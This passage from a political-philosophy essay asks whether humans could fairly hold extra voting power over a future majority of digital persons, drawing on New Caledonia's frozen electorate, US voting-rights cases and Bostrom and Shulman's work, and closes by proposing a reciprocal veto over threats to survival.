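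With digital persons, arrivals would matter more than deaths. If the number of digital persons doubled every year, newcomers would be a majority after little more than a year. After ten years, fewer than one in a thousand would have been present at the founding to agree to its terms, even if none of the founders had died.

Madison replied that later generations inherit what earlier ones built, and can fairly also inherit some of the obligations. He had in mind public debts, such as those from the war of independence. He added that letting all laws lapse would make property rights less secure and invite conflict, and that people who do not object to an old law tacitly consent to it.

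Humans' strongest argument is that digital persons would inherit power stations, universities and courts that humans had built, and might owe something in return. But people can fulfil an obligation like this, so it wouldn't justify permanently giving digital persons' votes less weight. Humans born after the founding would also have inherited these things without building them, yet their votes would still count for more.

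Tacit consent would be a poor basis for the guarantee. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea. A digital person who first became conscious on somebody else's computer would be in much the same position.

Inherited advantages can also outlast any reason for them. When Madison's contemporaries accepted equal Senate seats for each state, Virginia had 13 times the population of Delaware. California now has 68 times the population of Wyoming. Judge Doyle warned in the Colorado case that a built-in political advantage tends to survive as "a vestige of the dead past".

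### New Caledonia's restricted electorate

Recent law gives more support to the claim to have been there first. France annexed New Caledonia, a group of islands in the south-west Pacific, in 1853 and took much of the land of its Indigenous people, the Kanak. Most Kanak could not vote until the 1950s. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to another minister that only a majority of people from outside the Pacific would hold off Indigenous demands for independence in the long run. He recommended large-scale immigration by French citizens. By the 2019 census the Kanak were about 41% of the population.

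Dozens of people died in fighting over New Caledonia's independence in the 1980s. Peace agreements followed in 1988 and 1998. The second, the Nouméa Accord, acknowledged the harm that colonial rule had done and promised up to three referendums on independence. It also kept recent arrivals from voting in those referendums and in elections to the provincial assemblies, some of whose members form the territory's legislature, the Congress.

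French citizens whom these rules excluded complained to two international bodies. In *Gillot v. France* (2002), the UN Human Rights Committee considered the referendum rules, which required ten years' residence to vote on the accord in 1998 and generally 20 years' to vote in later referendums. The committee found no violation of the right to vote. It accepted that a people deciding its own future could limit the vote to those with strong enough ties to the territory, and noted that the complainants could still vote in French general elections.

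In *Py v. France* (2005), Bruno Py, a university lecturer who had moved from mainland France to New Caledonia in 1995, challenged a rule that barred him from voting in elections to the Congress because he had not lived in the territory for ten years. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for France, relying on an article of the European Convention on Human Rights that allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. The court cited New Caledonia's violent recent past, the ten-year rule's role in calming the violence, and the territory's transition towards self-determination.

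France then made the rule stricter. According to the Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest civil court, the Constitutional Council had read the law in 1999 as admitting anyone who had lived in the territory for ten years, whenever they came. A constitutional amendment of 23 February 2007 froze the electorate, so that people who had arrived after 8 November 1998 could not qualify however long they stayed. Neither *Gillot* nor *Py* approved the freeze, because *Gillot* was about referendums and *Py* was about the earlier rule. The share of French citizens on the general roll who could not vote in provincial elections rose from about 7.5% in 1999 to 19% in 2023.

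The freeze also kept 10,569 people born in New Caledonia from voting in provincial elections, according to a report for the Assemblée nationale (2026), the lower house of the French parliament. Of these, 4,145 had the customary civil status that many Kanak hold, so the rule excluded some of the people it was meant to protect.

In May 2024 the French parliament debated a constitutional amendment to admit anyone with ten years' residence. Riots began on 13 May, and 14 people died. That October the French prime minister abandoned the change, as PINA's *New Caledonia’s controversial constitutional reform will not go ahead* (2024) reported.

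On 12 July 2025, French ministers and New Caledonian parties signed an accord at Bougival, near Paris. According to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, it would have created a State of New Caledonia within the French constitution and a New Caledonian nationality whose holders could vote in provincial elections. The main pro-independence coalition, the FLNKS, withdrew its signature in August. In September the Constitutional Council upheld the frozen electorate, reasoning that it does not breach the principles of universal and equal suffrage, according to the Cour de cassation. A constitutional amendment had created the freeze, so the ruling mainly shows what the French constitution permits, much as *Reynolds* did for the US Senate.

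*Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), an article in the Basque nationalist weekly Enbata, reports that on 2 April 2026 the lower house stopped the bill to carry out the accord. On 20 May it agreed to admit people born in New Caledonia to the electoral roll, but refused by one vote to admit voters' spouses. By the provincial elections of 28 June, 10,519 locally born people had joined the roll, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026).

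At the end of 2026 the freeze still excludes most people who arrived after 1998. One of the pro-independence parties that had signed the accord decided in August that the accord was over (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027*, 2026). In late November the minister for overseas France said she would respect the local parties' choice not to resume talks before the French president's term ends in 2027 (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *Avenir institutionnel*, 2026).

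New Caledonia also weights votes a little. According to figures in Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, the South province had 66% of the 192,584 voters on the special roll in June 2026 but elects 32 of the 54 members of Congress, or 59%. A vote in the mainly Kanak North province is worth about 1.4 votes in the South, far less than the five-to-one ratio in the earlier example of a guaranteed third for humans.

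### Whether humans could make the same claim

The Kanak relied on more than having been there first. France had taken their land and kept most of them from voting, and its prime minister had then recommended outnumbering them with settlers. Humans would have suffered nothing like this from digital persons, who would have been made by other humans. Humans would have a similar complaint if a government or company mass-produced digital voters to take control of a country. But digital persons who already lived there would have the same complaint, and a rule about recent arrivals would address it without giving anyone extra votes for being human.

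Fiji may be a closer comparison, because Britain shipped about 60,000 Indian labourers there between 1879 and 1916, mostly to work on sugar plantations. By the middle of the twentieth century, Indo-Fijians outnumbered indigenous Fijians. After two military coups in 1987, a new constitution reserved 37 of the 70 seats in the lower house for indigenous Fijians and 27 for Indo-Fijians, although the two groups were about the same size. Most Indo-Fijians were descendants of people who had come to work for someone else, and they had nowhere else to vote. The same could be true of digital persons whom companies had created as workers. Indigenous Fijians could at least cite a colonial wrong to justify their extra seats, but Fiji still abolished ethnic seats in 2013.

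The rulings on New Caledonia also depended on a transition that was supposed to end. Its voters were to decide whether to become independent, so it made sense to ask first who belonged to the people deciding. A permanent human guarantee would not lead to any such decision. Humans might ask for extra votes only until the two groups learned to trust each other, but a transition can last a long time. In New Caledonia, the third referendum took place in December 2021, and the restriction has remained in force for five years since. Gosselin's report for the lower house, *Projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à la Nouvelle-Calédonie*, treats the transitional framework as having run from 1998 to 2021. A left-wing group in the French Senate, the Sénateurs CRCE (2025), reads the Constitutional Council's ruling as resting on provisions with no end date.

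Residents excluded from New Caledonia's restricted electorate can still vote for the French president and parliament. A digital person whose vote counted for a fifth of a human's in the only legislature would have no other vote. New Caledonia's rule also depends on residence rather than ancestry, so it admits many long-settled Europeans. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence member of the French parliament quoted in Enbata, calls the restricted electorate an instrument of peace and not a privilege for one community. Humans could not make the same claim about a rule that explicitly favoured them.

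The FLNKS had fought hardest to keep the electorate closed, but it accepted that people born in the territory should vote. Tjibaou told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the FLNKS had already agreed to a bill giving them the vote. Digital persons who came into existence in a shared society would be as native to it as the human children born there.

### Soldiers in Texas

Long-settled people often fear that newcomers will outvote them, but courts have been less sympathetic to this fear in cases that don't involve a colonial wrong or a transition. The Texas constitution barred anyone who moved to the state while serving in the armed forces from voting there until they left the service. Herbert Carrington, an army sergeant from Alabama, had made his home in El Paso with his wife and two children and owned a small business there. Texas argued that soldiers voting together could overwhelm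 the small communities near their bases, and that many of the soldiers would soon move away.

In *Carrington v. Rash* (1965) the US Supreme Court ruled for the sergeant by seven votes to one. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that Texas could check whether each soldier really lived there, but it could not settle the question by "fencing out" a whole group of residents because of how they might vote.

The town beside an army base is a fair model of a human minority, because its people were there first and the newcomers are many, arrive suddenly, and share an employer who may influence them. By Stewart's reasoning, the town could ask newcomers to prove that they had settled, but could not deny them the vote for fear of their opinions. Giving digital persons a fifth of a vote out of the same fear would be milder than excluding them. But Carrington could have objected to a fifth of a vote on the same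 grounds, because he had settled in Texas and the state was still judging him by how other soldiers might vote.

The contrast between Texas and New Caledonia is imperfect, because pro-independence leaders in New Caledonia also worried about how new residents would vote. The cases still differ because France was trying to undo the effects of colonial rule, which included the arrival of many of those residents. Texas had no such wrong to put right, and humans would not have one either unless somebody had created digital persons to outvote them.

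### Whether makers may set the terms

Humans could be the makers of digital persons, whereas nobody in Texas or New Caledonia made the newcomers. In the seventeenth century Robert Filmer, an English defender of absolute monarchy, argued that begetting children gives fathers natural authority over them, and that kings inherit this authority from Adam. John Locke replied that parents are hardly makers, since they do not know how a child's body works. He also argued that parental authority exists for the child's benefit and ends when the child grows up.

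Engineers who designed a mind would come closer to being makers than parents do, although AI developers today don't understand most of what goes on inside the systems they train. Locke's point that parental authority ends when children grow up applies to digital persons whoever made them. If they could reason as well as human adults from the start, their makers' authority would soon end.

A subtler argument appeals to the benefit of existing at all:

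1. A digital person would not exist if its makers could not attach unequal terms.
2. Its life is well worth living even on those terms.
3. Nobody can complain of a condition without which they would not have had a life worth living.
4. So a digital person cannot complain of having less than an equal vote.

The third premise is too broad, because it would excuse slavery as well as giving someone a fifth of a vote, which is much less bad. In 1982 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for money, to have a child and hand it over as a slave. Without the deal they would not have had the child, whose life is worth living even in slavery. Almost everyone thinks the child has still been wronged.

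The first premise also holds only at the moment of creation. Once a digital person exists, giving it a full vote would not undo that. A company might say it would build no more digital persons if they had equal votes. That could be a reason to think about how many we want, but it doesn't show that those already alive should have less than an equal vote.

A maker's claim would also not belong to humans in general, because only a few companies would make the first digital persons. A farmer on the other side of the world would have had no part in it. Digital persons would probably design most later digital persons, so if making someone earned extra votes, most of those votes would eventually go to digital persons.

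### Minds designed to agree

Makers might avoid all these complaints by designing digital persons who are content with the guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one way to protect humans for the long term might be to create a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to keep the protections and who design later generations to want the same. They think letting humans keep their property rights and some social privilege could be a defensible practical compromise, especially if the digital minds approved.

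They compare outnumbered humans with minorities that societies preserve at great expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison works for income and property but does not support extra votes. Elderly and disabled people may receive costly care but still have one vote each, rhinos have no vote, and the king by convention does not vote.

People's consent is usually evidence about whether terms are fair, but it stops being evidence when it has been engineered. Suppose that people who form their own opinions would approve of fair terms 80% of the time and of unfair terms 20% of the time. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the terms are fair should become 80% confident after hearing one such person approve. But if a mind's makers designed it to approve 99% of the time whether or not the terms are fair, its approval should leave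 the observer at 50%, and so should the approval of a billion copies of it.

Bostrom and Shulman accept much of this. They hold that informed consent does not reliably protect AI systems engineered to give it, even systems as capable as a human adult. They would also avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. On Kolodny's view, people have reason to object to having a superior even if they have learned to like it. This conflicts with the reply that a smaller vote, unlike misery, harms only those who mind it. Around 1909, more than 300,000 people signed a petition by British women against votes for women, but their signatures did not make the law fair to the women who wanted to vote.

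Even so, Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to give AI systems particular motives. Few people object when parents teach children to respect their elders and their country's institutions, though many would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to the same end. They see two differences between such an edited child and a digital mind. Programmers have to give a digital mind some motives, whereas parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone. Engineers might also be able to give a digital mind motives that fit together, while an edited child might have other desires underneath and grow up guilty or frustrated.

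These are good reasons to think that makers may design digital persons to care about humans, but weaker reasons to think that makers may design them to accept a lower place. The makers could instill fairness and a dislike of cruelty, and let digital persons work out for themselves what humans are owed. If digital persons then supported a guarantee after hearing the case against it, their support would be some evidence in its favor, whereas built-in support would reflect only what the makers wanted. Makers who built in that support would also control many votes, like the party in the earlier example that builds 30 minds to pass a measure.

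Engineered support would also remove most of the need for the guarantee. If a large majority of digital persons reliably wanted to protect humans, they would do so even if everyone had an equal vote. If later generations did not want to, humans would need the extra votes but could no longer say that digital persons agreed to them.

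## Protecting humans without unequal votes

Humans who could not count on digital persons' consent might still have good reasons to want protection, but those reasons support unequal votes only if less unequal measures would fail. In *Reynolds*, the U.S. Supreme Court used this argument against extra power for rural areas. Chief Justice Warren wrote that the constitutional system "amply provides" for protecting minorities by means other than giving them majority control of a legislature, though he did not list any.

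Warren was writing about a quarter of the population electing most of the legislators, not about giving humans a third of the seats, but the principle behind his remark still applies. If two measures would protect humans about equally well, a society that owes equal standing to all its members should choose the one that takes less from digital persons. Supporters of unequal votes therefore have to show that the alternatives would leave humans in significantly more danger, not just that the alternatives could fail, since unequal votes could fail too.

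### Rights and courts

In *Rights and Votes*, the legal scholar Levinson (2012) describes rights and votes as two ways to protect a minority. A constitution can forbid decisions that would harm the minority, or it can give the minority enough power to stop them.

Rights can protect humans while leaving everyone's vote equal, and they can protect even a single person. If a law cut off the only drug for a disease that 300 people had, a right to medical care could save them. Guaranteeing humans a third of the seats would help those patients only if other humans took an interest in their case. Rights can also cover more than freedom from interference. South Africa's constitution, for example, guarantees access to food, water and health care. A shared constitution could promise humans the same and promise digital persons enough electricity to keep running.

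The drawback is that somebody has to write the list in advance. Levinson quotes James Madison's warning that an incomplete list of rights "is not safe", because people may conclude that anything it omits is unprotected. A right to clean air might not cover waste heat from data centres that made a region too hot for humans. A broader right, such as one to a liveable environment, would cover the heat but leave more to the judges, whom a digital majority might appoint. Votes are more flexible because people can use them against dangers nobody foresaw.

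### A higher threshold for everyone

In April 1968, Roane County, West Virginia, voted on whether to borrow $1.83 million for school buildings. The proposal won 51.55% of the vote but failed, because the state required 60%. Four similar proposals had already failed with majorities of between 52% and 56%. Under this rule, two votes against a proposal cancelled three in favour, and supporters sued, arguing that their votes counted for less than their opponents'.

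The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Gordon v. Lance* (1971). Chief Justice Burger accepted that any departure from majority rule gives a minority disproportionate power. But this rule applied to borrowing for any purpose, and he found no identifiable group that it singled out. Georgia's county units, by contrast, had reduced people's voting power because of where they lived, whichever way they voted. Burger also thought it reasonable to make borrowing harder because debts bind children and people not yet born. The same reasoning could apply to a decision to build over farmland that later generations of humans would need.

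A 60% rule would therefore be much easier to reconcile with equal standing than extra votes for humans, although, as May's theorem implies, it would favour existing law. But it would not protect humans very well. With ten digital persons for every human, a united human population could block a proposal if just over 34% of digital persons also opposed it, instead of 45% under majority rule. If digital persons voted as a bloc, humans would lose under either rule. With a thousand digital persons for every human, opponents would need nearly 40% of digital persons even if every human joined them, so the human votes would hardly matter. Raising the threshold until humans could block proposals alone would let any other group of their size do the same.

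### Separate majorities on a few questions

New York required a new county charter to win a majority among city voters and another among voters outside the cities, so either group could block this one kind of decision. In November 1972, Niagara County voted on a charter that would create a county executive. City voters approved it by 18,220 to 14,914, but voters outside the cities rejected it by 11,594 to 10,665. The charter failed despite an overall majority of 2,377 votes, and a similar one failed in the same way two years later.

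All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to uphold the rule in *Town of Lockport v. Citizens for Community Action* (1977). Justice Stewart distinguished a referendum on one question from the election of legislators who will decide many. In a referendum, a court can ask whether the proposal would affect one group very differently. If it would, the court must still ask whether giving that group more power discriminates unfairly. New York's counties and towns provided overlapping services, so a stronger county government might weaken the towns. The rule also gave both groups the same veto, and Stewart saw no sign that it favoured either.

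*Lockport* gives some support to a human veto over a law that would divert water from farms, but none to a guaranteed third of the seats in a general legislature. Even a veto would have to rest on a real difference of interests between the two groups. The Court had earlier struck down rules that let only property owners vote on local borrowing, or that let a majority of them block it. The owners argued that their taxes would repay the debt, but tenants would also pay through higher rents. Human owners of data centres might make a similar argument for a veto over property law.

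The size of the group that can block a measure also matters. People outside the cities cast 40% of the votes in Niagara County, so about a fifth of all voters could block the charter. A human veto would let a much smaller share of voters block a measure, and in *Gordon*, Burger expressly left open whether a state could give a veto to a very small group.

A society might instead give humans more say in a body that has one narrow task and doesn't make general laws. In *Lockport*, Stewart mentioned an earlier ruling that let a water storage district give more influence to the people its work affected most. An irrigation authority could give extra votes to humans, who need the crops, and a board managing backup power for data centres could give them to digital persons.

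### A guaranteed share of resources

Shulman and Bostrom think that, for ordinary humans, having 0.01% of resources might be at least 90% as desirable as having everything. In a later paper, they say a plausible case could be made for giving present-day humanity much more, such as 10% of accessible natural resources and wealth, spread widely, though they find this case weaker than the one for giving everybody at least a fantastically good life.

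How privileged humans would be under such a guarantee depends on the number of digital persons. With ten digital persons for every human, a 10% share for humans would be slightly more than an equal share. With a thousand for every human, the same share would give each human about 111 times as much as each digital person. At that ratio, a 0.01% share would give each human a tenth as much as each digital person, though in a rich enough society that could still be plenty.

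A resource guarantee would leave votes equal, and digital persons could reasonably prefer paying for it to letting a small minority block laws. But money would not protect humans from every harm. It would let them buy food, but not breathable air if the legislature decided to pollute their region.

The wealth would also be easy to tax or seize. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate but on the timescale of digital minds, humans would have to live through far too many of them. If a typical country seized a group's property once a century, and politics sped up a thousandfold, humans would face a seizure about every five weeks.

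### Separate political communities

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live as two groups under something like Rawls's "law of peoples", his account of fair relations between societies. They also ask whether a human could choose to live under the artificial persons' constitution, or an artificial person under the human one. With separate communities, everyone could have an equal vote in their own community, and a human majority could run the human one without a guaranteed share of power.

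Separate countries for humans and digital persons would work best if the groups had never mixed. A human country could limit how many new digital residents it admits, as countries limit immigration now, and still give equal votes to the digital persons who already lived there. But it could not fairly expel them or take away their citizenship to preserve a human majority. South Africa's apartheid government did something similar when it assigned Black people to supposedly self-governing homelands and treated them as foreigners in the rest of the country.

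Separation also gives people no vote on what their neighbours do. Levinson points out that self-government for one group nearly always lets it harm others and leaves it exposed to harm from them. If digital persons filled the neighbouring country with power stations, the smoke would cross the border, and humans would have given up their say over it. Self-government can also protect local oppression, as it did in the American South before the Civil War, so digital persons in a human country would need rights against its human majority.

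The table compares these measures with a guaranteed third of the seats, assuming 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital persons.

| Measure | What it protects | Inequality between votes | How a hostile majority could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights and courts | Listed needs and freedoms, even for one person | None | Appoint compliant judges or ignore their rulings |
| 60% threshold | Existing law | None between persons, but two "no" votes cancel three "yes" votes | Vote as a bloc |
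| Separate majorities on a few subjects | Existing law on those subjects | 4.5% of voters can block a proposal if they are all human | Ignore the human vote or claim that a law is about something else |
| Guaranteed resources | Whatever money can buy | None | Tax or seize the wealth |
| Separate communities | Most of life at home | None within each community | Pollute, blockade or invade |
| A third of the seats for humans | Influence over all legislation | One human vote is worth five digital votes | Vote as a bloc, or refuse to seat the human members |

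### Do rights last without power?

Defenders of unequal votes can reply that the other measures are only promises. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Rights, wealth and borders protect people only while those who hold power respect them.
2. In a society with a large digital majority, digital persons would hold most of the power.
3. People with power of their own can resist when others stop respecting their rights.
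4. So humans need a guaranteed share of power in order to keep everything else.

According to Levinson, Madison expected a determined majority to ignore a list of rights in the US Constitution, and relied instead on a structure of government that would let threatened groups defend themselves. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of democracy similarly. When elites feared revolution, poor people could not trust a promise to share wealth, because the elites could break it once the danger had passed. Giving poor people the vote was more convincing. The legal scholars Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman recommended that countries with unreliable courts protect small shareholders mainly through voting rules rather than bans on particular abuses.

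Warren's opinion in *Reynolds* makes a similar point, quoting an 1886 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court called voting a right "preservative of all rights". This is a reason for everyone to have a vote, but not for anyone to have five. It also applies to digital persons, whose rights would be less secure if their votes counted for less.

The argument's weakness is that a guaranteed share of votes also depends on others honoring it. Officials have to count human ballots at the agreed weight, seat the human members and treat a vetoed law as void. A majority that would ignore a court order to feed humans could also ignore a human vote against starving them. Levinson finds it odd that nobody seems to have explained why voting arrangements should last longer than rights, though he thinks recent research has begun to. After Reconstruction, Black Southerners seem to have lost their votes as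 easily as their rights. Before the Civil War, white Southerners relied on their power in the Senate to protect slavery, but a hostile president could have acted without the Senate.

Humans might look for an outside enforcer. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two groups that distrusted each other could build one together, or the less capable group could design it and the more capable one inspect it. This would fail if humans could not design a capable enough system. Bostrom and Shulman think many such systems would need at least human-level intelligence, so the enforcer might itself be a digital person, built to serve. Even a perfect enforcer would give humans no reason to prefer votes to rights, because it could enforce a right to food as easily as a guarantee of a third of the seats.

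Still, votes can sometimes protect humans when rights fail. Suppose a digital majority obeys the constitution but tends to read it in its own favour, and its judges sincerely decide that a right to "adequate food" means 1,500 calories of paste a day. Humans could not easily prove the judges wrong, but they could vote against this ration, and officials who follow rules would find a vote count harder to reinterpret than the word "adequate". Votes also let humans object before a law takes effect, when it is easier to change.

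Extra power can therefore give humans more protection if the majority is lawful but biased. The danger in the example comes from biased judgements about human needs, so the example supports giving humans extra power over food, air and water, but not over tax rates, school holidays or whether a digital person may own a computer.

### A veto over threats to survival

A constitution might give humans this narrower power on the following terms:

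1. If a law plausibly threatens humans' food, water, breathable air, medical care or protection from deadly heat and cold, a majority of humans can block it.
2. Digital persons can do the same if a law plausibly threatens to delete them or to cut off the power or hardware they need. Only those under threat vote.
3. A court decides whether the threat is plausible, but not whether the risk is worth taking.
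4. The legislature can pass the law again once it has removed the threat.
5. The veto lapses after ten years unless a majority of all voters, with one vote each, renews it. The constitutional rights to food, electricity and so on remain.

Suppose the legislature votes to move electricity from irrigation pumps to new data centres. Experts disagree about whether harvests would fail. The court finds the threat plausible, and humans reject the law by 5 billion votes to 3 billion. The legislature then builds more solar panels before it moves any power, and the revised law passes.

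Next, the legislature votes to close the only factory that makes an obsolete chip. A million digital persons run on that chip, and 900,000 of them vote to block the closure. The law can go ahead once the state has offered to move them safely to newer hardware.

A third law lets digital persons buy, at a fair price, the machines they run on. It threatens nobody's survival, so humans cannot veto it. An owner who buys food with the rent from those machines might object, but the objection fails if the state already guarantees every human enough to eat, because the owner then loses only income. A resource guarantee would therefore help limit the veto to laws that threaten survival.

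If a law would clearly cause a famine, a court can strike it down under a right to food, so the veto adds nothing. The veto matters when the danger is plausible but unproven, because it lets humans decide for themselves how much risk to accept. A constitution could instead tell judges to suspend any law that plausibly threatened lives, without a separate vote. That would be still more equal, and I think a society with trustworthy courts should prefer it. The veto passes the necessity test only if judges can recognise a plausible threat but cannot be relied on to weigh it fairly.

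### What reciprocity changes

If only humans had a veto, digital persons would see that the constitution took threats to human lives more seriously than threats to theirs. Under the reciprocal rule, anyone whom a law endangers enough can gain the power to block it. This answers much of the objection about equal standing. It also answers Dahl's question about why one minority should get special protection and not others, since the chip users qualify for the same reason as humans.

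A drawback of the survival veto is that very small groups can block laws. Just over half a million chip users could stop the factory's closure in a society of 88 billion. Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution let its ethnic groups block one another, and Levinson notes that some scholars blame the resulting deadlock for the failure of its government. The survival veto is less likely to cause deadlock, because it covers few laws and the legislature can overcome it by removing the danger. These limits would also make it hard for humans to demand unrelated favours in return for their consent, though they could still delay a useful law by exaggerating its risks.

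A veto favours existing law even when both groups have one. Humans could still block a law that guaranteed digital persons electricity by taking it from farms, so a society should secure digital persons' basic rights before granting vetoes. If there is too little electricity to keep everybody alive, vetoes cannot settle who should get it.

### What expiry changes

Giving the veto an expiry date addresses Waldron's complaint about people who entrench their own judgement against everyone who comes later. If the veto turns out to be unnecessary, humans cannot keep it by blocking its repeal. The expiry date also fits Bostrom and Shulman's advice to avoid making too many permanent choices early.

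But ten years may be too long for digital persons. If their number doubled every year, nearly all of them would have arrived since the last vote on the veto, and the fastest thinkers would experience the wait as thousands of years. A vote every two years would give digital persons more control over the arrangement but make humans less secure.

Expiry also weakens the veto when humans might need it most, because a digital majority that had turned against them could wait for the next renewal and vote against it. The veto would therefore protect humans from careless laws and brief hostility, but not from lasting hostility. Requiring a human majority to approve ending the veto would close this gap, but it would also make the review pointless, because humans could keep the veto forever.

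### The inequality that remains

Everybody would have one vote in ordinary elections, and humans would have no extra say over most laws. But when a law threatened the food supply, each human would in effect have two chances to stop it, first in the general vote and then in the humans-only vote. A digital person whose own survival was not at stake could vote only in the general one.

Humans might also be able to use the veto more easily than digital persons could. Nearly all humans need the same food, air and water, so the constitution can list their needs in advance. Digital persons who ran on different hardware might have to show, group by group, that each law they wanted to veto endangered them. Also listing the needs that digital persons have in common would reduce this difference but not remove it.

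Choosing the judges could bring back the inequality that the rule was meant to avoid. If the digital majority appointed all of them, humans might not trust their findings. If humans appointed half, 9% of the population would choose half the court. One compromise would require both human and digital representatives to approve every judge, though either side could then leave seats empty by withholding approval.

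These inequalities are harder to see as ranking humans above digital persons than a rule that makes every human vote worth five digital votes on every subject. A digital person might still dislike losing to a human minority over an irrigation law, but could use the same power against a law that would have them switched off.
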